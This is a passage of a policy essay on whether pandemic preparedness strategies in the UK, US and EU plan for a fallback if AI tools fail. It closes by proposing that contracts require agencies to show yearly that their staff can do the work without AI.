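The UK Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) sets out 12 principles. One is to hold a broad range of skilled people, equipment and infrastructure, and another is to plan for dependence on foreign supply chains. A fallback for AI would fit under either, but neither mentions one.

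The American national biodefence strategy dates from October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so it could hardly have addressed dependence on today's AI. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* urges the government to revise the strategy. Outside advisers mostly want more AI. In July, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI a technology priority, with investment in surveillance, countermeasures and safeguards for the models. Two doctors, Terry Adirim and Amy Molten, are more wary. In a CIDRAP commentary, *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, they argue that public health agencies are adopting AI tools without adequate checks.

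Two sets of European rules come closest to legally requiring organisations to keep staff who can work without AI. One covers computer failures in medicine factories, and the other, the EU's cybersecurity law, requires important health organisations to plan for keeping their services running. An organisation could comply with either by replacing one AI with another. Governments could prevent this by requiring, in contracts for AI in pandemic response, that the agency show once a year how well its staff can do the job without it.
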